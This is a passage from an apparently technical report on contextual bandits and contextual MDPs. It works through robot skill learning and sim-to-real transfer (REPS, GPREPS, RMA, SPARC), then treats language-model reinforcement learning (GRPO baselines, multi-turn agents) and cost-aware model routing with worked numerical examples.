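Contextual relative entropy policy search, or contextual REPS, is a widely used algorithm for problems of this kind. It repeats three steps.

1. In each of $N$ trials, observe the context $c_i$, draw a movement $\omega_i$ from the current policy, run it, and record the reward $R_i$.
2. Give each trial a weight proportional to $\exp\big((R_i - V(c_i))/\eta\big)$.
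3. Refit the policy to the weighted trials.

The policy is usually a normal distribution over movements. Its mean, $a + Ac$, is linear in the context $c$, and its covariance $\Sigma$ determines how much the robot explores.

To compute the weights, the algorithm looks for the distribution over pairs of context and movement that has the highest expected reward under two constraints. First, the relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one may be at most $\varepsilon$, which keeps the policy from changing too much based on what happened to work in the last few trials. Second, the distribution of contexts must stay the same, because the robot doesn't choose where the targets are. The first constraint gives rise to $\eta$, and the second to the baseline $V(c)$.

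Suppose the robot has thrown twice at a near target and twice at a far one, and that $\eta$ is 1.

| Throw | Reward | Weight with baseline | Weight without baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near target, first | −1 | 0.44 | 0.875 |
| Near target, second | −3 | 0.06 | 0.118 |
| Far target, first | −6 | 0.44 | 0.006 |
| Far target, second | −8 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

Without the baseline, the two far throws would have less than 1% of the total weight because every far throw scores badly, so the policy would learn almost nothing about far targets. With the baseline, the algorithm compares each throw with others at the same target. Here $\eta = 1$ corresponds to a limit of about 0.33 on the relative entropy. A tighter limit would make $\eta$ larger and the weights more equal. When contexts are continuous and never repeat, the algorithm keeps only the averages of some context features fixed.

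Contextual REPS still needs thousands of trials. Kupcsik, Deisenroth and colleagues (2013), in *Data-Efficient Generalization of Robot Skills with Contextual Policy Search*, reduced this number by adding Gaussian-process models of the robot and its surroundings. Their GPREPS algorithm uses real trials only to fit the models. It then generates artificial contexts, samples a movement for each, predicts the outcomes, and applies the REPS weights to the predicted rewards.

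In the main GPREPS experiment, a simulated robot with four joints threw a ball at targets between 5 and 15 metres away and up to 4 metres high, without losing its balance. Each throw had 41 parameters, ten for each joint and one for the moment of release. One model predicted the robot's motion, another how the ball left its hand, and a third the ball's flight. After ten throws to fit the first models, GPREPS ran one more throw after each policy update. Each update used 500 artificial throws, with 20 predicted outcomes for each. GPREPS found a good policy within 30 to 40 throws in all 20 runs. The robot missed most targets by less than 10 cm, though the error rose to half a metre for high, distant ones. Contextual REPS without models needed at least 5,000 throws and sometimes got stuck with a poor policy.

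The researchers also tried a single Gaussian process that predicted the reward directly from the context and the movement, much like the contextual Gaussian-process bandit used for tuning. It learned faster than REPS without models, but its final policies were worse on average and varied a lot. A pure bandit method ignores what happens between the choice and the reward. That information helped here because the flight of a ball is much easier to predict than a score that depends on 41 movement parameters.

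A longer paper, *Model-based Contextual Policy Search for Data-Efficient Generalization of Robot Skills* (Kupcsik, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2015), adds simulated table tennis and more detail on a hockey task. In that task, a robot arm shoots one puck at another to make the second puck slide a chosen distance. The context is the second puck's position and the chosen distance.

| Task | Where | Trials with GPREPS | Trials with REPS alone |
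|---|---|---|---|
| Ball throwing | Simulation | 30–40 | 5,000 or more |
| Hockey | Simulation | 120 | About 10,000 |
| Table tennis | Simulation | 150 | 4,000 |
| Hockey | Real arm | About 80 | None reported |

The reward clearly improved over the trials on the real arm, but no other method was tested on that hardware, so the hundredfold savings were shown only in simulation. The method is also limited to about 100 movement parameters, because at that size the covariance matrix has about 5,000 separate entries to estimate.

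Robots can also save trials when the context is only a goal. The path of a ball doesn't depend on where the target was, so the learner can score one recorded throw against any number of targets. *Factored Contextual Policy Search with Bayesian Optimization* (Pinsler, Karkus and colleagues, 2019) builds on this by separating *target contexts* from *environment contexts*, such as the mass of the ball. A throw with a light ball doesn't directly show where a heavy one would land. In simulation, the separation led to faster learning and better generalisation. In the regret theory for contextual MDPs, learning is likewise easier when the context changes only the rewards.

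### The robot's physics as context

A robot cannot plan several minutes of walking as a single movement, because each step depends on how the last one landed. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged A1 robot to choose target positions for its 12 motors 100 times a second. The state is 30 numbers, including the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body, and which feet touch the ground. The context is 17 numbers that describe the mass the robot carries and where that mass sits, the strength of each motor, the friction of the ground, and the local height of the terrain.

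Under this report's rule, terrain height is part of the state because it changes as the robot walks. The other variables are contexts, although the simulator resamples them during an episode, on average once every 250 steps in training.

The robot trained only in simulation, for 1.2 billion steps, which took about a day on a desktop computer. The same training on a real robot would have taken 139 days of continuous walking, with frequent falls.

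*Transfer from simulation to reality* is therefore a test in a new context. The simulator provides the training contexts, and the real robot on real ground is the test context. The test context can lie outside the training contexts in two ways. A variable may have a value beyond the training range, as when someone loads 12 kg onto a robot that trained with at most 6 kg. Or the real physics may not match the simulator at any setting, for example because the simulator does not model sand that gives way underfoot. Realizability then fails, and widening the simulator's ranges may not help.

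Engineers can reduce this mismatch by improving the simulator. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a 2018 project in which randomising the physics did not get a four-legged robot walking until the researchers modelled its motors more accurately. A 2019 project replaced the formula for the motors with a neural network fitted to real data, and its policies then worked on the real robot without further training, even for getting up after a fall.

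### Domain randomisation and its price

The most common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's settings from episode to episode and trains one policy on all of them. In contextual MDP terms, it maximises the average return over a context distribution that the designer chooses, usually with a policy that does not observe the context. Designers hope that the real robot resembles some of the contexts. According to He and Xu, a 2018 robot arm trained this way, with random masses, friction, damping and delays, could push real objects without training on hardware.

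A robot policy trained on varied conditions can become overly cautious if it cannot tell which condition it faces. Suppose a fast gait earns a reward of 10 on a dry floor and 0 on ice, where the robot falls, while a careful gait earns 6 on both. If half the training floors are icy, the best policy without memory or knowledge of the floor is to walk carefully everywhere, which averages 6 but gives up 4 on every dry floor. A policy that knew the floor would average 8. If fewer than 40% of the floors were icy, the fast gait would earn more on average, and the robot would fall whenever it met ice. The designer's choice of training distribution therefore determines whether the robot is too careful on dry floors or falls on icy ones.

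*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared policies for a humanoid robot trained with narrow, medium and wide ranges of physics parameters. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow ranges, 0.20 with the medium ones and 0.27 with the wide ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly differed. The researchers had already tuned the medium ranges for this robot, so the result doesn't give a rule for other robots.

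*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important physics as accurately as is practical and randomising only what remains uncertain. It also warns that implausible combinations of settings can teach the policy to ignore things that matter. He and Xu describe two methods that adjust the randomisation ranges automatically. One widens the ranges as the policy improves, and OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The other shifts the ranges until simulated movements match recorded real ones.

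Some designers accept more cautious behavior and train the robot for the worst fraction of contexts, using the conditional value-at-risk described earlier, or against an opponent that learns to push it over. According to He and Xu, this is worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise it reduces performance needlessly.

### A teacher that sees the physics and a student that infers it

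A policy that received the friction and payload as inputs wouldn't have to compromise between their possible values, but a real robot can't measure either directly. Kumar and colleagues' method, *rapid motor adaptation* (RMA), uses the fact that both values are available in simulation.

In the first stage, a teacher trains in simulation with the context as an input. An encoder compresses the 17 context numbers $e$ into eight numbers, $z = \mu(e)$, and the policy chooses its action from the state, its previous action and $z$. PPO trains the encoder and the policy together, so $z$ comes to contain the information about the physics that the policy needs.

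In the second stage, a student network $\phi$ learns to estimate $z$ from the last 50 steps of states and actions, which is half a second of walking. If the robot commands a joint to move and the joint falls short, the size of the shortfall carries information about the load and the ground. The simulator knows the true $z$, so this is ordinary supervised learning with the loss

$$\big\| \phi(x_{t-50:t-1}, a_{t-50:t-1}) - z_t \big\|^2.$$

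The researchers collect the data while the robot walks using the student's own estimates. If the robot used the teacher's values instead, the data would contain only smooth walking, and the student would not learn what to do after a stumble.

On the real robot, the student updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second. This is zero-shot transfer with a short memory, and it is a practical way to handle the hidden contexts discussed earlier.

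The table gives simulated results for physics drawn from slightly wider ranges than in training, averaged over three training runs with 1,000 episodes each.

| Method | Episodes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Teacher, which sees the true context | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation, context-blind | 62.4% |
| Student that estimates the 17 physical numbers themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA with the student switched off | 52.1% |

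RMA closed about 80% of the performance gap between domain randomisation and the teacher. Estimating the physical parameters worked worse than ignoring them, probably because half a second of walking doesn't always provide enough data to identify them. For instance, a heavy load and weak motors can both leave a leg short of its commanded position. The student doesn't need to distinguish such causes if the right response is the same.

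The real A1 robot walked over sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, and succeeded in 70% of its attempts to walk down steps on a hiking trail. The simulation had included no soft ground, vegetation or stairs. The robot also carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate.

These trials show that the policy works outside its training contexts, but they give little evidence of how much better it is than the alternatives. Most indoor tests had five trials per method. RMA succeeded in four of five trials on a 15 cm step down, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. To protect the hardware, the researchers compared RMA on the real robot only with the manufacturer's controller and with RMA without the student. Its 11-point lead over domain randomisation comes from simulation.

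### SPARC and a hundred unfamiliar cars

RMA's two-stage training is awkward because someone has to decide when the teacher is good enough and which single saved version the student will learn to match. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) trains both at once, so the student's target changes as the teacher improves. The student controls the car during training, which means the data include the mistakes it will have to recover from.

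They tested SPARC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, which has about 500 cars. Each car is a context, described by features such as its mass, size, weight distribution and drive type. To test extrapolation, they used a program to score how unusual each car was, then trained on the most ordinary 80% and tested on the other 100 or so. The table gives the percentage of test cars with which each policy completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

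| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
| Observation and recent history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| RMA | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
| SPARC | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Observation and true context | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

SPARC's lead over RMA was large on the 25-kilometre Nürburgring, but at Grand Valley it was about one car in a hundred, which is within the variation between training runs. On the short rallycross track, SPARC was slightly slower than the two simplest policies.

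The policy that received the true context was the fastest on every track with familiar cars, but with unfamiliar cars it failed more often than any other policy on two of the three tracks. Overfitting to the training contexts is a plausible cause, as it was for the two-legged walker that did badly when it was given its payload position. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the context, because this policy didn't receive the history, which may contain other useful information.

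In a second experiment, the researchers varied one car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training and between 50% and 150% in testing. SPARC finished laps in 99.9% of the settings outside the training range, and RMA in 99.2%. RMA failed mostly when the car was light and powerful.

An update to the game then changed its physics, and the researchers tested the old policies on the new version without retraining. The policy with the true context failed to finish with about 10% of the unfamiliar cars, and SPARC failed with fewer than 5%. The context described only the car, so it contained no information about the new physics, whereas SPARC's history of recent steps did. This is the SPARC result closest to a transfer from simulation to reality, but both versions of the game are simulators. Grooten and colleagues list tests on physical robots as future work.

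### Evidence from physical robots

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares domain randomisation with policies that infer their context, using a real Franka arm. The researchers trained all the policies in simulation, on the same randomised contexts, to push a box to a chosen place. One policy was context-blind, and the others received an estimate of the context from a network that read recent steps. The researchers trained this network in three ways: to predict the true values of the physical parameters, to help predict the next state, or, as Ndir and colleagues had done, to help the policy earn reward.

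The context-aware policies beat the context-blind one in every setting, both on the arm and in a simulated control task. The best way to train the network depended on the task. Even predicting the physical parameters helped, unlike in Kumar and colleagues' simulations. A single arm pushing a box is limited evidence for a general conclusion, but it shows that inferring the context can help outside a simulator.

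Other projects show that policies trained in simulation can work on real robots. He and Xu list a humanoid that walked outdoors using a network that read its own recent history, with no further training, and a racing drone that beat human world champions after its simulator was corrected with data from real flights. Some performance is usually still lost. In one project that recreated real scenes in simulation, policies trained in the simulator succeeded in 86% of real attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

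The evidence is weaker on which method is responsible for the results. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on robot learning, most of them about other kinds of transfer. In 145 papers, the experiments isolated the effect of what the robot reused, but only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied. Because the papers were hand-picked, the survey can't give rates for the whole field, but He and Xu found no independent replication among them.

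## Is the training of a language model a contextual bandit problem?

Training a language model is a contextual bandit problem if the model writes one answer and receives one score for it, like the robot's throw. It is a contextual MDP if the model uses tools or talks to a user over many turns before any score arrives, like the walking robot, which had to choose again many times a second.

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Later they use reinforcement learning to train it to write answers that score well. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the score may come from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on code. It may also come from a reward model, a network trained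 on people's choices between pairs of answers.

### The prompt as the context

*RAPID* (2025) sets out the usual mapping. The prompt $x$ is the context, the whole response $y$ is one action, and the score $R(x,y)$ is the reward. Prompts come from a training set $D$, and nothing the model writes affects which prompt comes next. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

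*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) describes machine translation work from before today's chatbots that treated a whole translated sentence as a single action.

This bandit has one arm for each possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the figure Yang and colleagues give for Llama-3, there are about $10^{511}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Learning is possible only because the same network generates every response to every prompt, so an update after one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses to other prompts.

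The learner is also in an easier position than the website choosing adverts. It can answer the same prompt many times and get a score each time, and no user suffers from the bad answers. Total regret during training therefore matters little. As in hyperparameter tuning, the final policy is what matters, especially how well it handles prompts it did not train on.

### The response as a sequence of tokens

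The same training can also be written as a multi-step problem. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends it. The reward is 0 until the response ends. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) presents any language-generation task as a contextual MDP of this kind, with the input text as the context. Engineers also use "context" for all the text in the model's input, but that text grows with every token, so it is a state by the definitions used so far.

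The two readings give every policy the same value, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the only correct answer has two tokens, and the model picks the first with probability 0.5 and then the second with probability 0.4. The model earns the reward 20% of the time, whether we treat each token as an action in an MDP or the whole answer as one arm of a bandit.

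This works because appending a token has a known, deterministic effect. The same tokens always produce the same text, so, as *REBEL* (2024) points out, the states add no information to the list of actions, and the whole list can count as one arm. By contrast, a walking robot that repeats the same motor commands may end up in a different place.

The agreement also requires a single score at the end, with no discounting. If each token reduced the value of the final reward by 0.1%, a correct answer would be worth 0.90 after 100 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. The bandit's score would then have to depend on length. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training systems leave out discounting.

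### Subtracting each prompt's own average

A score means little until the learner knows how hard the prompt was. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the most widely used training algorithms, handles this by comparing answers to the same prompt:

1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt and score each of them.
2. Subtract the group's average score from each score.
3. Divide the results by the group's standard deviation.
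4. Raise the probability of the answers with positive results and lower that of the others.

Suppose four answers to a hard prompt score 1, 0, 0, 0, and four to an easy prompt score 1, 1, 1, 0. After the second step, the results are:

| Prompt | Average score | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Easy | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

A correct answer to the hard prompt gets three times as much weight as a correct answer to the easy one. If the learner had instead subtracted the average of all eight scores, 0.5, every correct answer would have received a weight of +0.5 and every wrong one −0.5. The weights would then add up to −1 for the four answers to the hard prompt and +1 for the four answers to the easy one, mostly because one prompt was harder. Contextual REPS needed its baseline for the same reason, since far throws always scored worse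 than near ones.

In this example the third step makes no important difference. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.43, so the two correct answers end up at 1.73 and 0.58, which is still a ratio of three to one.

Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged and usually makes updates less noisy, as *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. GRPO's baseline, the group average, also includes the answer's own score. With four answers, this shrinks the average update by a quarter before the rescaling but keeps its direction.

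*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of answers and equally good baselines, the update is least noisy when every answer is to a different prompt. Experiments with eight answers per prompt confirmed that grouping adds noise, and the effect was larger when the prompts came from several domains. The paper proposes estimating each prompt's baseline from the model's own internal states, which needs far fewer repeated answers.

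### Objections to the bandit reading

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this kind of training hardly counts as reinforcement learning. They say the MDP reduces to a contextual bandit when the score arrives only at the end and every token gets an equal share of the credit. GRPO then amounts to supervised learning on the model's own answers, with positive weights for correct answers and negative weights for wrong ones. Their version of that simpler procedure did about as well as GRPO on school mathematics problems and number puzzles.

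The argument is sound but limited, because bandit problems often reduce to supervised learning in this way. Epoch-Greedy also passes weighted examples to a supervised learner. The supervised learner can't decide by itself which answers to try, and Samineni and colleagues agree that much of the method's value comes from this sampling.

Giving every token equal credit wastes information. Suppose the model solves a prompt 25% of the time. In one answer it writes a good first step, which raises its chance of success to 80%, then makes an arithmetic mistake and scores 0. The bandit update gives every token −0.25, including those in the good first step. If the chance of success at each point were known, the update could instead give the first step 0.80 − 0.25 = +0.55 and the rest 0 − 0.80 = −0.80. The two credits still sum to −0.25, but the good step is now reinforced.

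*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects that the bandit form gives no feedback on individual tokens, and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for token-level rewards instead. The usual reply, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is that the model doesn't need to explore how its environment behaves, because the effect of each token is known, and that the drawback is sparse feedback. PPO can assign credit within a response, but it requires training a second network, possibly as large as the model itself, to estimate the chance of success.

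But the reply covers only one kind of exploration, since the model still has to come across a good answer. On a problem that needs many correct steps in a row, it may almost never do so by chance, like the agent in the combination lock. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score 0, because each score equals the average. Even with a success rate of 1%, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time.

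### Agents that use tools

Treating a whole response as a single action in a contextual bandit stops working when the model's output changes what it sees next. An agent that searches the web, runs code or questions a user can't know the result in advance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that the agent's actions may be irreversible.

Suppose an agent has two turns to repair a program. A patch works 30% of the time if the agent writes it immediately and 80% of the time if the agent reads the error log first. If each turn is a separate bandit round, reading the log earns no reward because it repairs nothing, so the agent learns to patch immediately. The clinic that treated each visit as a separate round made the same mistake when it learned to withhold the drug.

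Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe the general case as a contextual MDP, in which the first prompt is the context. The three readings compare as follows:

| | Whole response | Token by token | Agent over many turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Prompt | Prompt | Task |
| State | Nothing further | Text so far | All outputs and replies so far |
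| Action | Response | Next token | One message or tool call |
| What happens next | The episode ends | The token joins the text | The environment replies, perhaps unpredictably |

Shani and colleagues tested the idea on simulated lessons between a teacher and a student. A small language model trained on comparisons of whole conversations did significantly better than models trained turn by turn. The researchers argue that raters of single turns are at a disadvantage because a question to the user can look worse than a direct answer until the user replies.

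Several newer papers use the same formulation. *SAPO* (2026) conditions each episode on a task drawn from a distribution. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) uses a contextual MDP to extend a single-turn method to conversations, but only in theory. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) shows theoretically that regret can grow more slowly than the number of episodes even when the algorithm has to infer the reward from each user's feedback.

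Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, also treat the task prompt as a context. They used a language model to grade attempts on a fine scale instead of pass or fail, which reduced the training data needed by a factor of about 1.8 on simulated robot tasks and 1.1 on mathematics problems. This improvement comes from the denser reward, so it is not evidence for treating the prompt as a context. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, prefer a POMDP because an agent rarely sees all the relevant information, such as the contents of files it has not opened.

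GRPO can still train such agents. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes a computer-using agent that attempts each task eight times, with up to 50 steps per attempt. GRPO doesn't need a model of the environment, because the environment's probabilities don't depend on the network's weights and so drop out of the update. But each score now depends partly on randomness in the environment's replies, and a single score covers every turn of an attempt. Li, Zhou and colleagues found in *Turn-PPO* that PPO was more robust than GRPO on tasks with many turns.

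### One turn as a bandit

In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) return to the bandit formulation more carefully. They train the model on only one turn of a long interaction and treat everything before it as the context. This is valid if the reward for that turn captures how the choice affects the agent's later success, so they check for that first.

Chen and colleagues also check that the agent's choice of action affects the reward. In one group of attempts, the agent gave the same kind of polite refusal every time, yet some attempts scored 1 and others 0 because of what happened later. Subtracting the average would have rewarded some refusals and punished others for no reason. To detect such cases, they hold an action fixed, replay the rest of the interaction several times, and measure how much of the variation in reward comes from the action.

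The researchers tested the method on 200 tasks of each of two types from a tool-use benchmark. In one type, a tool the agent needs becomes available only partway through. In the other, the user supplies a necessary detail late. They trained the agent on either the turn before or the turn after the missing item arrived.

| Missing item | Turn trained | Success before training | Success after training |
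|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After it arrives (selected) | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Tool | Before it arrives | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Detail | Before it arrives (selected) | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Detail | After it arrives | 43.5% | 44.5% |

Training on all turns at once reached 45% on the second type, although the model had scored almost perfectly in its training environment. The comparison with 47.3% is weak, since the difference is about five tasks and the multi-turn figure comes from one run. The first type gives better evidence, because training on the selected turn doubled the average success rate over four runs, while training on the other turn lowered it.

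### Choosing a model for each query

Companies can also use a contextual bandit to decide which language model should answer a query. The query is the context, the available models are the arms, and the reward combines the quality of the answer with its price. This *routing* problem is closer to the website's than training is, because there are few arms, real users receive the bad answers, and the router sees the result only for the model it chose. *ParetoBandit* (2026) notes that trying every model on every query would multiply the cost by the number of models.

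Suppose a large model costs 1 cent per query and a small one 0.1 cents, and 70% of queries are easy. The large model answers 96% of easy queries and 85% of hard ones correctly, while the small model answers 95% and 40% correctly.

| Policy | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Always the large model | 92.7% | $10.00 |
| Always the small model | 78.5% | $1.00 |
| Small for easy queries, large for hard ones | 92.0% | $3.70 |

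Routing cuts the cost by 63% here and loses less than one percentage point of accuracy, but only because the models perform almost equally well on easy queries and a router can recognise those queries. *ParetoBandit* caps the average cost per query and adjusts a penalty on spending to stay under the cap.

Model routers reuse the algorithms that choose adverts and news. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes a router that uses LinUCB to choose among 16 models, with the type of task, the topic and the complexity of the text as the context. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) predicts the missing rewards from old benchmark results, and reports a better balance of accuracy and cost than ordinary bandits or fixed rules.

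Conversations cause the same difficulty for a router as for an agent. A cheap model's vague reply may earn an acceptable score now but lead the user to ask three more questions. According to *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), choosing the best model for each message separately is enough only if what the user writes next does not depend on the conversation so far.
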